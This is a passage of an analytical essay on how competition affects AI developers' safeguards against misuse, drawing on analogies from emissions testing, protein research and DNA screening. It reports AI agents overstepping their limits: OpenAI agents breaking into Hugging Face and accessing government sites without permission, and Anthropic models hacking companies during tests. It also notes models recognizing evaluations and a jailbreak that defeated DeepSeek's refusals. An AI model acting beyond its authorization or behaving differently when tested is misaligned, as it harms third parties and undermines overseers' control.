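New York requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested and licenses private garages to do the testing. Most drivers want to pass whatever their car emits, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage a driver chooses. The state sets the price of a test, so garages can attract drivers by being lenient but not by charging less. A loyal customer brings in repair work worth far more than the test, and a driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

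Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, used records of 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages to see whether garages with more competitors were more lenient. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage and the area where it was tested. For each extra rival within that distance, a garage passed about one in 100 of the cars that should have failed.

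Nearby garages might pass more cars for reasons other than competition, such as learning tricks from each other. Bennett and colleagues therefore compared cases where competition should matter more with cases where it should matter less.

| Garages or cars | Change in pass rate per extra nearby rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All | +0.09 |
| Garages in their first year of testing | +0.29 |
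| Established garages | +0.07 |
| Cars from 1996 to 2000, whose test is easier to manipulate | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About 0 |
| Luxury cars, whose owners switch garages less often | About 0 |
| Garages that test only their own organization's vehicles | No increase |

This pattern is hard to explain without competition. If garages were only learning tricks from their neighbors, those that test their own vehicles could have learned them too. But the study was observational, and garages choose where to open, so unmeasured differences between neighborhoods could explain part of the pattern.

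The effect is also small. Earlier studies in New York, California and Mexico estimated that garages fraudulently pass between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail, and one more nearby rival accounts for only about 1%. Most of the cheating therefore seems to happen without an extra competitor nearby, although a garage can also lose drivers to rivals farther away.

Like a driver looking for a lenient garage, the security engineer who left Claude for a model that would finish the job can benefit from leniency that puts other people at risk. But the engineer was doing legitimate work, so an AI company that loosens a filter may be correcting a real fault, whereas a garage that passes a car that should fail is breaking the law. AI companies can also win customers with lower prices or better models, so they depend less on leniency. If they respond to competition as the garages did, safeguards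 will be weakest at new companies that need customers and in products whose users can easily switch.

Carmakers seem to respond similarly. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that found more cheating on emissions where competition was fiercer, as measured by a carmaker's market share and by how many similar models a buyer could choose instead.

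### Races to publish protein structures

Competition could also lead a developer to rush its safety tests without breaking any rule. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, face a similar choice between speed and care. The first team to publish a structure gets more of the credit. A public database records objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data.

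In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how often other scientists would cite its structure. Teams working on structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely to face a race than teams working on structures at the 10th percentile. They also finished about two and a half months sooner, and their structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

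Promising proteins might be harder to work on. To check, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups that aimed to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and published papers on only about a fifth of their structures. These groups spent more time, rather than less, on promising proteins, and the quality of their structures fell less steeply. Hill and Stein attribute the difference of 0.4 standard deviations between the two kinds of team to competition.

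The same researchers also ran a survey that randomly varied competition, which neither the New York study nor the game did. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project and told some that a rival team was very unlikely and others that one was very likely. Those told to expect a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, and scored 3.4% lower on a list of precautions, such as repeating key experiments. But the answers show only what people think they would do, and 309 of the roughly 3,000 biologists invited completed the survey.

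The biologists cut their planned time by a third but dropped few of their planned checks. An AI developer that launches a model early may therefore not have skipped its safety tests. The database suggests that haste can still lower quality, perhaps because people do the same checks less thoroughly.

Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. An AI developer can likewise improve a weak classifier after launch, but it cannot recall released model weights or undo an attack. A poor protein structure mainly hurts other scientists, who can check its quality before they use it, while the victims of AI misuse have no such warning.

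*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams whose rivals solved a protein structure first were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work. According to iSchools, an association of information schools, the 877 structural biologists surveyed for the paper greatly overestimated both the chance of coming second and the harm it would do them. If AI executives make the same mistake, good evidence on how much a late launch hurts a company could reduce the pressure to rush, even if the number of rivals stayed the same.

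### When competition improves care

Competition often makes firms more careful. Bennett and colleagues cite research linking competition to better health outcomes and more punctual delivery. Patients want to survive, so a hospital that provides poor care can lose them to a better one. Tsoy's travel agencies value safety for the same reason.

Competition can also lead hospitals to seek gains for their own patients at other patients' expense. Bennett and colleagues describe a study of American liver-transplant centers by their co-author Snyder, which found that competition led centers to exaggerate how ill their patients were, by admitting them to intensive care unnecessarily, to move them up the waiting list. Moving one center's patients up pushed other patients back. Because rival centers did the same, the order of the list ended up much as it would have if every center had been honest, and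 the effect on patients' health was negligible.

Competition can lead a hospital to perform better surgery and file more dishonest paperwork, since its patients benefit from both. Competing AI developers may likewise make their models more accurate while weakening the filters that keep criminals out, because most customers notice the accuracy but get little benefit from the filters.

Competition can also leave care unchanged when firms have little room to lower it. New York's emissions test reads the car's own computer. A mechanic can cheat by erasing the computer's stored faults, but this also resets several indicators until the car has been driven some distance. The test allowed two reset indicators on a 1999 car but only one on a 2002 car, which made cheating harder on the newer car. Garages had just as much reason to please the newer car's owner, yet extra rivals had almost no effect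 on pass rates for the newer cars. A rule that leaves an AI company less discretion over a safeguard might similarly protect the safeguard, even if the company faces just as much competition.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have a dual-use problem much like that of AI developers. A laboratory sends them a genetic sequence and receives DNA that it could use to develop a vaccine or rebuild a dangerous virus. Scientists demonstrated the danger in 2002 by making poliovirus from chemicals. Private groups responded in the mid-2000s with screening software that suppliers could choose to use, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*.

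Suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids that screen their orders check each one for sequences from dangerous organisms or toxins, and check who the customer is. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* explains guidance in which American health officials recommended both checks and asked suppliers to keep records of any dangerous sequences they sold. A 2024 federal framework let suppliers choose their own screening software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

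Many of the largest suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids screened orders before any law required it. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, an open letter from June 2026, attributes this to the companies' understanding of their role in preventing misuse and maintaining public trust. Competition evidently does not force every company to abandon safeguards that mainly protect outsiders.

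Competition seems to make safeguards harder for DNA suppliers to afford. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that a White House policy issued on November 5, 2026 acknowledges that responsible suppliers have had to compete with others that skip safeguards. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, adds that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. It is unclear how much business careful companies lose, but major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole US market, as we would expect if screening put them at a disadvantage.

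Even a few suppliers that do not screen can leave a large gap. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security, wants more than 80% of suppliers to check both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If exactly 80% did, someone who tried five suppliers at random would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one that did not screen.

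That person would also contact four careful suppliers, on average, before finding a careless one, and any of the four could alert the authorities. Monrad and colleagues therefore want to keep criminals uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. Such secrecy is difficult with AI models because anyone can test what a model refuses, and researchers publish comparisons.

The November policy requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of a DNA sequence, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new funding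 for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover companies, laboratories or individuals that use only private money.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in *Science*, describes other gaps that critics have found. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who welcomes the policy, warns that a terrorist could order many short pieces from different suppliers and join them together. AI developers face the same problem when users split up a harmful task. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy applies only in the United States, and that people can modify DNA without ordering it from a supplier. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work.

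Only Congress can extend the requirement to every supplier. The signatories of the June letter, including scientists, security experts and former White House officials, asked it to act during the current session (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). NTI supports combining two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into one that would cover every supplier. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the House bill, introduced on August 31, as still in committee. Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) reports that the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing their own measures. It also suggests that American rules could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want to keep selling to American customers.

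DNA suppliers have some advantages over AI developers. They can compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences, while a question to an AI model may give no clue to its purpose. They also ship a physical product, so they can hold an order while they check the customer. An AI company that made users wait a day for an answer would lose most of them.

The closest equivalent to an open-weight model is a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The November policy requires new machines to refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. It does not require owners to replace existing machines, which Gronvall considers a continuing risk. AI developers would struggle to copy even the rule for new machines, because users can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing requests.

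## What developers have done under competitive pressure

AI developers compete hard, so their conduct is the most direct evidence of how competition affects misuse risk. Since 2025, several have shortened safety tests or released models before publishing safety reports. Some have also held back models that customers would have paid for. It is difficult to tell how much competition influenced either behavior, because every leading developer has rivals, which leaves no comparison group.

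### Shorter safety tests

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week with newer models. One tester called the change "reckless," and some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons. City AM attributes the shorter tests to competition with Google, Meta and xAI.

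Thorough testing is expensive. The costs include outside experts, specially made data sets, engineers and computing power, according to the newspaper's sources (quoted in Goldbach, 2025). One demanding test is to train a model further on specialist material to see how dangerous a determined user could make it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gave a result from this kind of test only for an older model, GPT-4o. OpenAI also tested intermediate versions of some models rather than the released versions, which a former employee called bad practice.

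OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that the intermediate versions were nearly identical to the final ones. It said that there was no agreed method for the further-training tests, and that it tested models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are."

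Automation probably explains some of the reduction in testing time, since a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But a team that gets one week instead of 26 must work 26 times as fast to do the same tests, and automation does little to speed up a trial in which novices attempt a laboratory task. On the other hand, the structural biologists who expected a rival planned to finish much sooner while dropping few of their checks. The reports show that OpenAI was in a hurry, but they do not identify any danger that the shorter tests missed.

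Outside testers had similar complaints about American developers in July 2026. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some say they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. Larger tests also use more computing power, testers often share a single connection with capped usage, and models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a hard hacking test would require him to buy secret software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. One developer told him its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

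Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the testing periods are short because developers give access voluntarily, and testers "have to stay on their good side." A developer in a hurry can therefore shorten outside testing without breaking any rule, and a tester who objects may worry about getting access to the next model.

### Late safety reports

Developers usually publish a model card or system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what dangers they found. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety beforehand. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in late August. Before the card came out, Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous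 capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results.

Both companies may have finished their tests on time and been slow to write them up. For the model in the earlier example, which earned an extra $3 million a day until a rival matched it, delaying release by three weeks to finish a report would cost $63 million. Competition could explain why neither company waited, but not why they had not started writing earlier. Doing so would have cost very little, which suggests that the reports were a low priority. The timing matters a good deal to outsiders, who had no way to check the companies' tests in the weeks when many people first tried the models.

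### Grok's images of real people

The most visible failure to prevent misuse also involved xAI. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok to edit photographs of real people to show them in underwear or sexual poses, and Grok often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

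Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors that Grok had made. On January 9, 2026, X restricted image generation in replies to paying subscribers. Within a week it announced that it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations that month. In early February, Reuters reporters could still get Grok to produce images of real people in revealing clothing.

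The victims were outsiders, as expected from the first premise, and many of the images reached the public through X, the same company's social network. X announced new limits within days of the outcry, so a lack of technical means does not explain why it had not tried them earlier. Competition might, because a newer chatbot needs to stand out and xAI had advertised Grok as less restricted than other chatbots. But Musk also objects in principle to what he considers censorship by AI companies. Both his views and xAI's commercial interest favored a less restricted chatbot, so it is impossible to tell from this episode which mattered more.

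### Tests of Chinese open-weight models

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. When given a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusal training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

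DeepSeek had described the problem more mildly in a paper in *Nature* the same month. The company rated the built-in safety of its R1 model as moderate, about the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and said that a separate filtering system made the model much safer. But people who run private copies of R1 do not have to use the filter.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad, so it has some interest in results that make DeepSeek look bad, but a gap of 86 percentage points is too large to dismiss for that reason. The gap is hard to explain by competition alone, because American companies compete with DeepSeek and with each other, and their models refused far more often. DeepSeek has less computing power to devote to safeguards, and it may have considered the risks less serious. Chinese developers also don't all behave alike. Moonshot deliberately weakened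 Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before releasing it.

### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, responds to the concern that competition may reward profit over safety. It is meant to make companies' safety practices easy to compare, so that poor practices hurt a company's reputation.

Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers relied mainly on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures. Five of the companies also completed a survey from the institute. The indicators cover risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and "existential safety," meaning preparation for AI that could escape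 human control. The companies did worst on existential safety.

The 2026 AI Safety Index, which grades companies from 0 (an F) to 4 (an A), gave Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. No company did better than a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got Fs. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the grades do not certify how safely any model performs. They cover governance and disclosure as well as effective safeguards, so a company could score well and still sell a model that criminals find useful.

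Part of the gap between the companies may exist because some disclosed less than others. All three that got Fs were among the four that did not answer the survey, and reviewers who work from public documents can give little credit for precautions they cannot see.

All nine companies have strong rivals, yet their grades range from C+ to F, so the presence of competitors alone cannot explain the differences. Competition may affect some companies more than others. The three highest grades went to the companies with the strongest public models, which have more money for safety staff and perhaps less need to win customers by being lenient. Similarly, among the New York garages, extra rivals had the largest effect on new entrants. Competition may also lower every company's grade, but an index of companies that all have competitors could not show this.

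### Anthropic's delays

In the cases that companies have made public, Anthropic has given up the most to prevent misuse. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October 2026 post in which Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. One was to delay the general release of its Mythos-class models, which are very good at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had the models in February 2026 but let only a small group of cyber defense partners use them until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking and made them generally available.

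Amodei wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." By October, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software. If that means Anthropic was about eight months ahead of Chinese developers in this skill, it had almost no customers for the models during half of that lead. Amodei also said that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biology filters as a selling point against it, as we would expect from the third premise. He was defending his company against a critic, and his post gives no dollar figure for any of the losses.

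Anthropic announced further delays on November 30, which some news reports treated as a single decision. The delay that most directly concerns misuse is a pause on the general release of new frontier models, which has pushed back some launches. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring.

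Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft, which also helps prevent misuse, and to improve its alignment, meaning how well the model follows people's intentions and values. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

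The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, thinks the delay will do much less for safety. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the group's forecasting model predicts a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, though the group considers this slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues, so most progress does not depend on the new model's release.

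Amodei and Lifland could both be right. A company that releases a product six weeks late may lose much of its lead while delaying dangerous capabilities by only a few days, or about a twentieth of the product's delay. This estimate leaves out any good the company does with the extra time, such as making its model weights harder to steal.

The group expects more from another Anthropic measure, an experiment in which the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Lifland's model predicts that continuing this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

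Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. These transfers leave fewer people to build models, and they are harder to reverse quietly than a promise.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has also slowed down, mostly because of what its models did on their own. During a security test in July 2026, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training on August 18 and shifted resources toward safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cites as a further reason early evidence that Astra, a model in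 development, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety framework.

By September 11, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. It paused training again later that month, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. It then held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI wanted to balance that persistence against unauthorized behavior.

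EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to cover all internal uses of its models that involve tools, along with most other uses. OpenAI says its pause in training and evaluation hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

Google's best-known steps, its limits on AlphaProteo and the protections it added after an early-warning alert in 2025, are narrower.

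The table lists the main delays at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 that the companies presented as their own choice.

| When | What the company did | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic limited its Mythos-class models to cyber-defense partners | Safeguards against hacking were not ready |
| August | OpenAI paused frontier training | Its agents had broken into another company, and a coming model might be critically good at hacking |
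| September | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model might act without authorization |
| November | Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers were not good enough |
| November | Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | Security of the weights, and alignment |

Only Anthropic's two release delays were mainly about misuse. Developers have a stronger self-interest in preventing the other problems, since an AI agent that breaks into a company's systems exposes its developer to lawsuits and may damage the developer's own computers. OpenAI's pauses are therefore weaker evidence that developers will make sacrifices to protect outsiders from criminals.

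### What employees fear

Even these delays may not satisfy the people building the models. Drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, Mills (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* that in November 2026, many employees there no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Researchers and employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

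An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us," and pointed to the delay in pretraining. The employees fear what executives may do later. The companies had not released the models in question when Mills wrote, so the report is evidence that they had shown restraint until then and that some people inside them doubted it would last.

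Keeping a model private protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but the model itself can still cause harm. Gioino (2026) reports in *We can't trust them completely* that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off during the test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's models were also running without their public safeguards when they hacked three companies during testing.

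A developer that withholds a model from customers loses sales, but it can still use the model for research and may keep or even extend its technical lead. A company that expects research to be worth more than this year's revenue therefore gives up less than it seems to by withholding a model, and withholding does little to slow the race between developers. Anthropic's 14-day wait is unusual because it limits the company's own use of the model, which is the use that matters most to its lead.

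### Competition and other causes

Competition could explain the shorter tests and early launches. Amodei calls a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition "very real." Mills (2026) describes the financial pressure behind this race in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and developers have to earn a return on that spending while keeping customers from switching to cheaper open-weight models. This gives developers a motive, but it doesn't prove that competition caused the behavior, which could have other causes.

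Overconfidence may also explain why developers neglect misuse risks. The managers who shortened OpenAI's tests may have believed that a week was enough, and they could have believed this even if OpenAI had no rivals. The chemists in the Urbina case neglected misuse because it had never occurred to them. But competition can itself increase overconfidence, since a company that wants to launch has a reason to accept a reassuring test result. In that case, asking managers why they shortened a test would not reveal the role competition played.

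Technical difficulty can also explain weak safeguards. Nobody knows how to make an open-weight model that skilled users cannot retrain, so DeepSeek could not have solved that problem by spending a little more. Difficulty is a weaker explanation when other companies have already taken the precaution in question. DeepSeek's American competitors had made their models much better at resisting a common jailbreak, and OpenAI and Anthropic had published safety reports on launch day many times before xAI released Grok 4 without one.

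Governments have pushed developers in both directions. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approved access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI opened the model to the public on July 9. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) compares this to an earlier directive to Anthropic to restrict its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of their hacking ability. The slow release of GPT-5.6 was therefore the government's decision rather than voluntary restraint by OpenAI.

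Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, though critics noted that the agreement still allowed broad military use.

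Anthropic's dispute with a government customer is the clearest case of a rival taking business that another developer had refused on principle, but it doesn't fit the argument about misuse very well. The government openly stated what it wanted, and Anthropic lost the work because it would not change its terms, whereas an ordinary misuse safeguard mostly drives away customers who mean no harm. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause during the dispute, so it is hard to say whether its rivals or the government influenced that decision more.

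Delay caused by a shortage of computing power can also look like caution. At a staff meeting in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed pausing voluntarily alongside rival developers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that around the same time the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much capacity. A company that cannot serve more customers gives up less by delaying its next model. The shortage would have made OpenAI's safety concerns easier to act on, but it doesn't show that they were insincere.

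A single company can have different motives at different times. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it suffers in the near term, and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that are not obvious. The same seems true of the other developers.

### When restraint is cheap or profitable

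A developer with a long lead can hold a model back and still release it before anyone matches it. Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from the public for four months and still had something unusual to sell in June. A company four months behind would have had nothing comparable to withhold. In the race models, too, a firm far ahead gains little from extra speed. Anthropic's restraint is therefore evidence of what a leader can do, and weaker evidence of what the same company would do if it fell behind. Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that a company behind the American leaders can also make a sacrifice, though this one probably lost it few customers.

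Restraint can even be good for business. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts. When the company announced in November that it was delaying the training of its latest model, its shares rose about 7%, days after a stock-market listing that had raised $81 billion, the most on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Investors evidently did not expect the six-week delay to seriously harm the company.

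The rise in the share price may have less flattering explanations. Nolan notes that rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption, which the company had not confirmed and some experts doubted. A developer that delays a model for fear of what it can do also tells investors that the model is very capable. Investors may have bought the shares because of that capability, or because of the prospect of regulation that smaller rivals would find harder to meet, but one day's trading is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

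If publicity about danger helps a company, competition will reward visible precautions. A delayed flagship model makes headlines, but if a company loosens a classifier to catch 90% of dangerous requests instead of 95%, almost nobody outside notices, except perhaps customers glad to get fewer refusals. A developer could therefore gain a reputation for caution from a few dramatic delays while competition weakened its everyday safeguards. No public evidence shows that Anthropic or OpenAI has done this, but it would be hard for outsiders to detect.

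### Measuring the effect of competition

The known cases are a biased sample. Companies announce the sacrifices they make for safety, and unhappy employees tell reporters about shortcuts. A launch that went ahead on schedule after adequate tests is not news, and a safeguard that a developer dropped before outsiders knew of it may never become known. Counting the reported sacrifices and shortcuts would therefore mostly measure what companies publicize and what their staff leak.

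The New York study covered thousands of garages that used the same test but had different numbers of nearby competitors. For AI, researchers would need comparable records of when each model was ready, how many hours were spent testing it for misuse, and how much money and computing power went into safeguards. Researchers would also have to know what the developer believed about its rivals' plans at the time.

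With such records, researchers could study moments when competition changed for reasons unrelated to a developer's own safety plans, such as a rival's surprise launch or an order that took a rival's model off the market. The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 might have made a good test, because OpenAI briefly faced less competition from Anthropic. But the government intervened in the release of GPT-5.6 soon afterward, so any extra caution at OpenAI could have resulted from that intervention instead.

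Comparing products within one company would help rule out other causes of shorter testing. Suppose a rival unexpectedly launches a coding model, and a developer then tests its own next coding model for 20 days, down from 30. Better automation might explain the drop. If the developer also cut testing from 30 days to 27 for a biology tool with no close rival, automation probably saved about three days. Competition would be the most likely explanation for the other seven.

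Fewer days of testing could still be enough, so researchers would also have to measure the safeguards themselves. They could send each new version of a model the same set of harmful and legitimate requests, then record how many harmful ones it lets through and how many legitimate ones it refuses. Suppose that, after a rival's launch, a developer's filter refuses 5% of the legitimate requests instead of 10%. If it still lets through 2% of the harmful ones, competition has probably pushed the developer to build a better filter. If it now lets through 4%, the developer has reduced wrongful refusals partly by making misuse easier.

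## Norms and voluntary agreements

Developers can also try to ease competitive pressure themselves by agreeing on what a careful company does. No court enforces such a norm, but it can change what a company gains or loses by weakening a safeguard.

Norms can influence companies by making them easy to compare. If every developer publishes its misuse tests on launch day, a company that publishes three weeks late stands out. Engineers choosing an employer, banks choosing a supplier and investors choosing a stock can all count the delay against it. Norms also help companies know what to expect from each other. A developer that trusts its rivals to keep a strict filter has less reason to fear losing customers to them by keeping one too. Companies that cooperate this way can still compete on everything else.

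### Five factors that favor cooperation

Askell and colleagues describe when cooperation makes sense for a company. In their model, each of two developers either cooperates, by keeping up an acceptable investment in responsible development, or defects. A developer that puts the chance of its rival cooperating at *p* will cooperate if

*p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d*

Here *a* is a company's payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects while its rival cooperates, and *d* if both defect. Each of the five factors that Askell and colleagues identify changes either *p* or one of these payoffs. High trust raises *p*, and shared upside raises *a*. Low exposure means a company loses little by cooperating alone, so *b* is higher. Low advantage means it gains little by exploiting a cooperative rival, so *c* is lower. Shared downside lowers *d*.

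In the earlier example with two developers that each bear 30% of the harm, *a* is $5 million, *b* is −$25 million, *c* is $30 million and *d* is zero. Cooperating always pays $25 million less than defecting, so a developer will defect however much it trusts its rival. Suppose that under a norm, a developer that skips the safeguard while its rival adopts it loses $40 million because staff and business customers leave. Its payoff *c* falls from $30 million to −$10 million, and it will cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than 62.5% likely to do so. The table shows how each factor could help further.

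| Factor | Example for a misuse safeguard | Change in the numbers | Chance of rival's cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Outsiders confirm that the rival really screens requests | None, but *p* rises | 62.5% |
| Shared upside | Customers use AI more when all the main models are harder to misuse | Each gains $10 million more if both adopt | 50% |
| Low exposure | Few customers leave a company that adopts the safeguard alone | A lone adopter loses $15 million less | 40% |
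| Low advantage | More staff and customers shun a company that skips it | The penalty rises to $50 million | 50% |
| Shared downside | A serious incident would bring harsh rules for everyone | Each loses $10 million if neither adopts | 50% |

Low exposure is probably the hardest of these to achieve for cybersecurity filters, since an engineer whose request is blocked can switch models in minutes. It is easier for a bioweapons classifier that few customers ever notice. Trust is also difficult, because a company can test what a rival's model refuses but can't easily see how well the rival checks identities or monitors accounts.

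A norm is less promising in the deadlock, where each developer bears only 5% of the harm. Even with the $40 million penalty, a developer would have to be about 94% sure that its rival would cooperate before doing so itself. The developers would also have little reason to create the norm, so their staff, their customers or a government would have to push for it.

Companies face the same choice with every release, and Askell and colleagues expect this repetition to help them cooperate. A developer that loosens a filter has to consider that its rivals may then loosen theirs. But companies can also progressively lose trust if they misread each other. The competitor clauses in safety frameworks create this risk, because a developer that wrongly believes a rival has lowered its standards may lower its own, giving the rival a real reason to do the same.

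Self-regulation has a mixed record in other industries. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share good practice. American chemical companies have a similar program, Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues note that experts generally consider the nuclear program more successful, perhaps because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that plants in the chemical program released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants outside it. The data come from years when the program did not require outside certification, so a company could benefit from the reputation of membership without meeting the program's standards.

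### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can spread good practices. His "Race to the Top" relies on "market-like forces." His main example is recruits who tell other companies why they chose Anthropic. He reports similar effects through customers and the media, and compares them to Adam Smith's invisible hand, which people underestimate because nobody directs it.

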